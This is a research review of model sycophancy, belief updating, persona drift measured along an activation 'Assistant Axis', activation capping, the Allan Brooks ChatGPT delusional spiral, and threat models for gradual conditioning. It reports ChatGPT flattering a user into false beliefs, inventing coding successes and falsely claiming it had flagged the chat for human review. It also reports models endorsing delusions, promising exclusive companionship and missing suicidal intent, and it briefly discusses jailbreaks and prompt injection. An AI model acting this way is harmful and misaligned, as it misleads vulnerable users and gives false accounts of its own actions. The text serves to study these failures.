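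The direction of the shifts supports the same conclusion. A careful reader expects a conservative author to argue for conservative views, so only arguments that are better or worse than expected should change her mind, and a weak book should move her away from the author's position. Yet each of the seven conservative texts moved Grok's ratings, on average, away from its original positions. This would be justified only if Grok had started with too low an opinion of conservative arguments in general.

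He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn a related idea into a measurement that needs no answer key. If b is the probability that a rational reasoner now gives a claim and Δb is the next change in it, then

E[Δb | b] = 0

A reasoner's present belief, b, should not predict the direction of its next change, Δb. A reasoner who could foresee becoming more confident should already be more confident. The score is the slope of a line fitted to many pairs of b and Δb. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move five points further upwards than one that starts at 30%.

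He and colleagues found mostly positive slopes when models forecast events, discussed contested opinions or predicted the fate of academic papers. The models tended to become surer of their initial views as they reasoned. This is the opposite of being too easily swayed, and a developer who rewarded only stable answers could make it worse.

### Separating evidence from pressure

An experiment must vary the evidence while holding everything else fixed to tell justified updating from drift. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) does this with four versions of each scenario. If the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics, one version adds a relevant medical finding, another adds a demand from someone with a stake in the outcome, a third adds both and a fourth adds neither. Matched text fills the place of any missing finding or demand, so extra wording alone cannot explain a difference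 between versions. Researchers can then measure the effect of the finding separately from that of the demand, even though both favour the same conclusion.

The method is promising, but its results were unstable. Guo and Cui ran it on small open models, and the differences between models could change with the control text, sampling method or answer format. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction from the demand, so the pressure still influenced it.

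A second approach, used to study sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users more than the facts warrant), keeps a claim fixed and changes who makes it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four leading models factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This suggests that the models gave a weak claim too much weight, and that pleasing the user was at most a small part of the reason.

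Some influences, such as a user's politics, are clearly unjustified by this test because they have no bearing on the quality of an argument. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt the positions of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning users. The difference remained when the researchers varied the position separately from the user's politics.

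Measuring only how often a model gives way can make a stubborn model look reliable. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

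In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) report two rates. Unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when a user objects without giving a reason. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives evidence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist pressure, yielding on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but updating fell by about 50. Training for both goals at once reduced this trade-off but did not remove it.

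Both studies rely on questions with known answers, and most of their conversations last one or two turns. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations using logic puzzles in which a program works out after every turn which conclusions the evidence still allows. A model can fail by changing its answer when the evidence has not changed, by keeping its answer when the evidence has changed, or by reacting to something irrelevant. Unwarranted changes became more common as redundant evidence accumulated, and failures to update became more common as more turns passed before a correction. Among the irrelevant additions, appeals to authority harmed performance the most, and emotional or time pressure harmed it the least.

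Irrelevant history also affects models in real conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without that history. A profile summarising the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice, although GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Conversations unrelated to the user also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable.

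Political and moral questions remain the hardest case because no program can compute how far a chapter of Burke should move someone's view of rent control. Shapira and colleagues propose judging an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, and they leave open how much weight each kind of support deserves. One partial test would be to have a model read a conservative and a progressive book of similar quality in both orders. If its final opinion depended on which book came last, the order would be influencing that opinion, since the arguments in the context window would be the same either way.

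## Drift from the assistant persona in emotional and philosophical conversations

A model's answers alone do not show what changes inside it over a long conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore used the numbers a model computes while it writes to measure how close it is to its assistant persona. They tracked this measure through simulated conversations and found that models moved away from the persona in chats about personal troubles or AI consciousness, even without a jailbreak. They call this persona drift.

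### A direction in the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations vary with the text of the conversation.

Such a list is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If activations tend to lie further along some direction when a text has a certain property, the distance along that direction, called the projection, measures the property. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the projection is ⟨h, v⟩, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Li and colleagues measured refusal this way during their multi-turn attack.

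To find a direction in activation space for the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and analyst to jester and ghost. Each role had five prompts, and a judge model scored how fully each answer stayed in character. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get its position in that space.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The direction of greatest variation, called the first principal component, had a similar meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, consultant and analyst were at one end, close to the model's default manner, and roles such as ghost, hermit and bohemian were at the other. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation in the default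 manner minus the average across the roles. The two directions are similar, but the definition by subtraction is safer because the first principal component could mean something else in another model.

To test whether the axis influences behaviour or only tracks it, the researchers also pushed the models' activations along it as the models wrote. Models pushed away from the assistant took on other identities more readily. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant made the models give fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a villainous role.

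The axis seems to predate the training that creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the chat models and applied it to the base versions of Gemma and Llama, which lack that training and only continue text. When pushed towards the assistant end, these models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a spiritual calling. This fits the persona selection model's account of where the assistant comes from.

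The drift in therapy-like conversations is surprising because a therapist is among the characters that the assistant resembles. A possible explanation is that the models stopped acting as professional helpers and started acting as friends or companions, as they did in the worst conversations that Lu and colleagues describe.

### A hundred conversations in each of four domains

The simulated conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, Lu and colleagues invented five users, including a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when her therapist is unavailable. A language model then generated 20 topics for each user, giving 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 took turns playing the user so that the results would not depend on one model's quirks. People read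 the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

The models mostly stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, while Llama drifted most when the subject was AI consciousness.

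The simulated users were not entirely neutral, because they were told that the role-play was meant to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Users in all four domains had this instruction, so it cannot explain the whole difference between domains, but a conversation about consciousness offers far more scope for following it than a debugging session does. The averages for late turns are also less certain than those for early turns, because conversations stopped at different lengths and a late average could be based on as few as ten of them.

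To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues grouped the users' messages by meaning. Four kinds came before the replies furthest from the assistant:

- messages pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demands that it describe what its experience is like
- requests for writing in a specific, personal voice
- disclosures of emotional vulnerability, such as an account of hands that shook during a pottery class

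Requests for a well-defined task, technical questions, editing and practical advice kept the model close to the assistant.

### Does the drift build up?

The user's latest message predicts much of the model's position on the axis in its next reply, which complicates reading the average curves for therapy and philosophy as a gradual build-up. Lu and colleagues tested this using embeddings of 15,000 user messages. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured as R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

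The second figure suggests that the model's position depends mostly on the kind of message it is answering. This counts against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which each personal disclosure moves the model a little further from wherever it already was. In that case, the content of a message should predict how far the model moves. If the position depends mostly on the current message, a debugging question after an hour of personal disclosures should bring the model most of the way back to the assistant persona.

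However, the low figure for change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose position depended only on the latest message could also produce it. If the positions produced by successive messages had a correlation of ρ, the latest message would account for (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation in the change. For unrelated messages, that would be 50%. Messages in one conversation are often similar, and with ρ = 0.8, for example, it would be 10%, the figure that Lu and colleagues found. Most of the change would be hard to predict from the latest message alone because it also depends on the previous one.

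The high figure for position does not rule out an effect of history either, because the earlier conversation shapes the latest message. After eleven warm replies, a user might tell the model that it is the only one who understands them, but hardly anyone would open a chat that way. Such a message would predict the model's position well partly because it reflects the earlier turns. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the context.

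The drift may therefore build up in the exchange between user and model rather than inside the model. A warm reply invites a more intimate message, which draws a warmer reply. Even if each message depends only on the one before, the conversation can end far from where it began. The result for the user is the same either way, but the difference matters to developers because a model that reacts mainly to the latest message is easier to bring back than one whose internal state has drifted further with each turn.

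One case study suggests that a model that has drifted can return to the assistant persona, but only partly. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's projection dropped immediately. The projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when they asked for practical explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, after consistently complying with the earlier ones.

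Half of the reruns still contained no refusal. Without any jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to broadly similar questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that earlier text can still influence a model's behaviour after the model's position on the axis looks normal.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for an effect of history, using 57 real working sessions donated by users of coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might now name Python. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless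 filler with the same length and turn structure as the session.

The main comparison used one long session and 23 models. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was, and 17 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The latest message was the same in both conditions, so it cannot have caused the difference.

These results also qualify the finding that coding keeps a model close to the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues measured their models during coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject before measuring theirs. Technical tasks may keep a model close to that persona only while the tasks continue.

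In *ContextEcho*, though, the effect was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so real working text of any kind seems to loosen the assistant's manner. The contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, so a late snapshot may not have held much more text than an early one, which could explain why the effect did not grow. The shift was also mild and included harmless statements, such as a model telling a programmer that it likes Python.

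### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Leaving the assistant persona is not harmful in itself, and a user who asks for a ghost story wants the model to leave it. To test whether distance from the persona makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They recorded the model's position on the axis in each opening reply, then followed each opening exchange with 440 harmful requests in turn.

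The further a model was from the assistant in its first reply, the more often it complied with the harmful request in its second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while the rate among models far from that end depended heavily on the role they were playing. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon complied more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

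In this experiment, the model moved away from the assistant persona because it was explicitly instructed to play a role. The correlation therefore does not show that a model that drifted while a user confided in it for an hour would be equally willing to help with a crime. In such a conversation, the model is more likely to cause harm by agreeing with a delusion or encouraging the user to withdraw from other people.

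The evidence for those harms is a few individual conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening a consciousness in Qwen. The model hedged at first, but as the user kept objecting to its caution, its projection fell and it began to endorse the user's belief. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was cutting off other people. In a third, Llama claimed a special relationship with a distressed user and later missed signs of suicidal intent, responding with approval.

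These cases show that drift and harmful replies can occur together, but not how often they do. They also don't show which came first, because a model's activations must change whenever it writes a different kind of reply.

### Activation capping

Changing the activations directly is a better test of cause, and it may also prevent the harm. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At chosen layers, it replaces each activation h with

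h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the unit vector pointing towards the assistant and τ is the lowest projection allowed.

For example, suppose activations have two entries, v = (1, 0) and τ = 5. The activation h = (2, 4) has a projection of 2, which is 3 below the threshold. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds (3, 0). The result is (5, 4), which raises the projection to 5 and leaves the other entry unchanged. For h = (7, 4), the projection is 2 above the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, so adding (3, 0) to correct the first activation would also have moved the second to (10, 4).

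The name is slightly misleading because the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" only for an upper limit. It applies both floors and caps to a model's reasoning to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting how a task is graded.

Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 sample answers, some in the default manner and some in character. This threshold is close to the average for the default assistant. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them would fall below the threshold and be adjusted at least slightly. Anthropic, where some of the research took place, nevertheless describes capping as a light touch that intervenes only when activations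 leave their normal range.

The capping test used 1,100 combinations of a villainous role and a harmful question. The percentages come from *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Model | Layers capped | Harmful answers without capping | Harmful answers with capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 65% | 33% |

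Lu and colleagues report a fall of nearly 60%, but the figures in the table show a fall of about half, which is also how Anthropic describes the result. Either would be a large improvement without retraining, though the capped Qwen still gave harmful answers to two in five of these prompts.

Capping did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities. The researchers tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. Qwen's mathematics score went from 81% to 83%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers picked the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same jailbreaks and tests, so results on new ones would probably be a little worse. The tests also leave out fiction and role-play, where capping seems most likely to do damage because requests for a distinctive voice move a model away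 from the assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages to see whether capping also helps with drift. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness with suitable caution and did not endorse the user's theory. With the isolated user, it remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. Llama's reply treated the suicidal remarks as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues present these replies as better than the originals, but not as ideal for someone in crisis.

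Keeping the user's messages the same makes the comparison cleaner but also artificial. The later messages were responses to an encouraging model, and a user who had been getting measured replies might have calmed down, become angry or left. The replays also do not show whether the late replies need capping. Because capping was on from the beginning, the model reached the crisis with a history of its own sensible answers, which might have been enough to keep it sensible. Capping only the final reply, or only the earlier ones, would distinguish these possibilities.

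### Other languages, other models and real users

A developer using capping would have to recalibrate it for each language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate extractions in English scored 0.969 with each other. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 with the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Noise explains only part of the Swahili difference, since two Swahili extractions scored 0.886 with each other.

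The threshold transferred even less well. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state was below the limit calibrated on English, so capping would alter ordinary answers, most of all in languages with little text on the web. The choice of axis seems to matter less in practice. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the assistant persona, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points. Their prompts were machine translations that no person had checked, which may account for some of the differences between languages.

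Capping also requires the ability to alter a model's activations while it runs. Anyone can do this with an open model, but only the developer can do it with a closed one. OpenAI already reads activations with its activation classifiers, so at least one large company has such access. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the axis during use as a warning signal, and describe putting capping into production as an open challenge. Anthropic released a public demonstration that shows a capped and an uncapped model side by side, but no developer appears to have announced using capping in a product.

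The three models were small by commercial standards, and only Qwen was trained to reason at length before answering, a mode the researchers switched off. It is therefore unclear whether leading models drift in the same way. A single straight direction is probably also too simple to describe a persona, as Lu and colleagues concede.

Their other main concern is that simulated users may not behave like people. Real chat logs contain similar material. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that affectionate language and mistaken beliefs about AI sentience were typical of conversations in which users became deluded, and that conversations with these themes tended to be extremely long. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such episodes, and the chatbots still showed some of the same harmful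 behaviour. Both studies examined what the chatbots wrote, not their activations, so they support the link between these subjects and harmful replies but do not show that movement along the Assistant Axis is the cause.

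## The Allan Brooks case: a conversation that went wrong without an attacker

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three who lives outside Toronto, spent much of May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. He had no history of mental illness and was not trying to make the chatbot break a rule. He later shared his transcripts with the New York Times and with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. The Times published its report in August 2025, and DT Next republished it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines what OpenAI could have done differently.

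### From pi to a security emergency

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, identified this reply as the point where the chatbot's tone turned from accurate to flattering. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) counts only 36 messages between the first question about pi and a reply that placed Brooks ahead of leading physicists.

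Around midnight Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Each claim then became the premise of a larger one. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", described it as worth patenting and suggested applying it to cryptography. It wrote real programs for this at first, but when they made little progress it reported successes that had not happened. If the theory could break modern encryption, banks and governments were in danger, and Brooks had a duty to warn them. On 15 May he sent security agencies in Canada and the United States messages that ChatGPT had drafted. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of his findings, and two days later it told him that a security agency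 was probably watching him.

By then he was spending more than ten hours a day in the conversation and barely eating. ChatGPT then proposed a levitation machine and claimed to have decoded a signal from deep space. The newspaper asked the mathematician Terence Tao about the theory, and he found that it blurred the technical and informal meanings of its terms.

Over more than 5,000 exchanges, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. On 24 May, he described the work to Google's chatbot, Gemini, as a hypothetical case, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks then relayed each chatbot's arguments to the other for about half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the discoveries were false.

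### How the belief and the answers fed each other

A conversation can escalate like this without either side intending harm. Brooks wrote a slightly more confident message than his last, and ChatGPT matched his confidence. He took the answer as an informed opinion and became more confident still. The answer also stayed in the interaction history, which made another enthusiastic answer more likely. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever the scene has established. After days of discussing supposedly world-changing discoveries, advice to get some sleep and call a friend would not have fit the scene.

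Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, which would have been a sensible precaution if the answers had been independent of one another and of what he had already said. But a reassurance is evidence for a theory only if ChatGPT would have answered differently about a worthless one. Brooks's theory was worthless and ChatGPT reassured him anyway, so all the reassurances together should have counted for almost nothing. He had no easy way of knowing this. If each reassurance had doubled the odds he gave the theory, he would have been convinced well before the fiftieth, even if he had started out very sceptical.

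The people around Brooks did little to correct him either. The friends he sent screenshots to were excited, but they were judging text that ChatGPT had written. His brother was alarmed and suggested that Brooks was manic. When Brooks told ChatGPT this, it listed reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

A new chat might not have broken the loop, because earlier in 2025 OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory that carries details from one chat into the next. Training can also strengthen such a loop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will tend to reward replies that keep the loop going.

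A study described in Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) compares this build-up to gradual escalation. A grandiose claim that might trigger a safeguard if made suddenly can pass when a user reaches it in small steps. Unlike a jailbreaker, Brooks did not know where the conversation was going.

### Warning signs

Once he had broken free, Brooks told ChatGPT that someone had to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. Hours later it added that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a chat. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who had worked at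 OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to start a review since he left.

With the false report, as with the false discoveries, ChatGPT told Brooks that what he wanted had happened. A more trusting user might have stopped there, but Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team himself. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. A support agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards" only after further messages.

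OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the problem. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers for studying emotional well-being in chats. Adler ran some of them on part of the transcript, a sample of 200 messages according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025). Milton reports that the classifiers labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with the user and 91% as affirming that he was unique.

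Adler concludes that the signal existed but was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That is a fair criticism, since OpenAI had built the tools, but it does not mean that the classifiers flagged Brooks's chats in May and someone ignored the warning. Zeff notes that OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in practice, and that it is unclear whether the company was running any on live conversations at the time. The high rates also come from one sample of one man's chats. A maths tutor who confirms a pupil's correct answers also shows unwavering agreement, and if the classifiers had wrongly flagged 1% of the 700 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, reviewers would have had seven million harmless users to sort through.

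Another warning did reach people who could act on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. About two months later, Brooks asked his question about pi.

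### What OpenAI acknowledged and changed

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

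The same statement describes a second weakness, which fits the Brooks case better. In its example, a user says that after two nights without sleep they feel invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. No safeguard has worn down in this example, because the model never treated the message as a risk. Brooks received extravagant praise within a few dozen messages and a false reassurance on the first night, so the conversation's length cannot explain how the trouble started, though it may explain why ChatGPT kept going for nearly three weeks.

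OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model earlier that month and introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted.

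Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the updated model behaved as intended in 92% of hard test conversations involving psychosis or mania, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had presented that earlier GPT-5 in August as an improvement on GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, yet it failed most of these tests. Experts who judged answers by hand saw a more modest gain. In a sample of 677, they found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

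OpenAI made the change most relevant to accumulated history in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can consult in later chats. The company had also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a chat. In long simulated conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The work did not cover delusions, so a user in Brooks's position would benefit only if the conversation also turned towards violence or self-harm.

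By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That is a large improvement, but a 1% failure rate would still mean 50 failures over 5,000 answers, roughly the number Brooks received.

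Outside tests on delusions had similar results, with reservations. A JAMA Psychiatry study, summarised by JAMA Network (2026), found that all three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic prompts, though GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed the conversation down, whereas Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions. Digital Trends reports that the AI lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

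### What caused this episode

The case probably cannot be blamed on the unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because it flattered users so heavily, and Brooks asked about pi after the withdrawal. He was presumably talking to the version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

The New York Times also gave excerpts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. At every point tested, both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so the models did not need a million words of history to reply this way. However, the excerpts included ChatGPT's own enthusiastic answers, which the other models received as if these were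 their own earlier replies. The test therefore shows that they would have continued the spiral at those points, but not whether they would have started one.

Gemini's sound answer on 24 May seems to show the opposite effect, because the model had no history with the user. The fresh chat probably helped, but so did a better question. Milton recounts that Brooks had consulted Gemini once before, with leading questions, and that it gave the flattering but conditional answer that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. The second time, he asked neutrally how likely it was that he was wrong.

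Clinicians disagree about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought that his cannabis use could have contributed. Brooks rejects the cannabis explanation because he had used the drug for decades without such problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Both assessments may be accurate, since Vasan read a transcript of the episode and the therapist saw Brooks after he had come out of it.

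Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2025, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and had not yet filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

### How common such episodes are

No study has measured how many people develop a delusion because of a chatbot. The largest dataset is OpenAI's. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. Many would have been ill anyway, since people with psychosis use chatbots too.

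Hospital records give a much narrower count. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center identified 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened a psychotic state, or 0.013% of the centre's psychiatric patients, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). The chatbot had amplified already distorted ideas in 18 cases and had triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. However, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, so a clean psychiatric history is not much reassurance.

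Such records miss anyone who recovers without hospital treatment, as Brooks apparently did, and anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots. Østergaard, who co-wrote a similar study, told PsyPost's *AI and mental health* that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". The records also cannot show that chatbots caused these patients to deteriorate, because some might have done so without one.

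*Who's in Charge?* found severe potential for what it calls disempowerment, which includes validating grandiose identities and beliefs about persecution, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the problem became more common over the period studied. The study counted conversations rather than people, and it did not check whether the potential harm occurred.

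A better estimate would have to come largely from the companies, because they have the conversations. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, warns that the companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

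## What gradual conditioning changes in the threat model

Allan Brooks's case is hard to describe in a threat model because nobody attacked him. A threat model is a security team's statement of the dangers its system should withstand. It sets out who acts, what they control, what they want, who is harmed and how long the effect lasts.

Security researchers usually start with the attacker. Villa and colleagues describe attackers by their abilities, such as whether they can alter the training data or only the text the finished model reads, and whether they can inspect the model's weights or see only its answers. They define security as a game in which an attacker with those abilities tries to make the system give an unhelpful or harmful result. A separate game, which they call completeness, tests whether the system behaves as expected when nobody interferes. Brooks's conversation would count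 as a failure of completeness, and a company that tested only against attackers would miss it.

The table compares explicit instruction attacks, gradual escalation and both forms of gradual conditioning on the same questions, and also lists what a defender could observe.

| | Explicit instruction attack | Gradual escalation | Deliberate conditioning | Unintended conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
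| Who acts | A user (jailbreak) or an outsider (prompt injection) | A user | A user or outsider who can add a lot of text | Users with no harmful aim |
| What they control | One message, or material the model reads | Their side of a conversation | Many messages, or material the model reads | Their own sincere messages |
| What they want | A specific forbidden answer or action | A specific forbidden answer or action | A general change in advice or tone | Help, company or information |
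| Who suffers | Third parties (jailbreak) or the user (prompt injection) | Mostly third parties | Whoever next asks for advice with that text in context | Usually the user |
| How long the influence lasts | One session, unless the system stores it | One session, unless the system stores it | As long as the text stays in context or in memory | As long as the text stays in context or in memory |
| What a defender could observe | An instruction, and often a forbidden result | A series of related requests and a forbidden result | One-sided content, with no forbidden result | A different answer from the one a fresh chat would give |

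### Harm without an attacker

A defender loses some standard remedies when there is no attacker. A company can ban a jailbreaker's account or block the sender of a malicious email, but banning a lonely user for telling sad stories would punish someone the company should protect. The company also can't judge the danger by how many attackers there are or how much effort an attack takes, because exposure depends on how people ordinarily use the product.

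The user may also be both the source of the influence and its victim. Tracking the source of each text could have contained EchoLeak, because the harmful email came from a stranger. In unintended conditioning, the text comes from the user, so the same method would assign it high trust.

If a reviewer would have approved each message on its own, the failure lies in how the product handled the whole conversation. The people who decide how much history to keep, what to store and how long a session can run are then more responsible than those who maintain the filters.

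The harm may also lie in advice that breaks no rule. In the medical part of BreakingBad, Yu and colleagues gave models stories about overwhelmed hospitals, shortages and disputes with patients. Several models then offered patients less reassurance and treated neglect as an unavoidable result of pressure on the hospital, though Yu and colleagues again give no rates. Many of these answers were still factually plausible, and a reviewer with a list of forbidden outputs would probably have passed them. To fault them, the reviewer would need a description of a good answer to a frightened patient, which is harder to write than a list of prohibitions.

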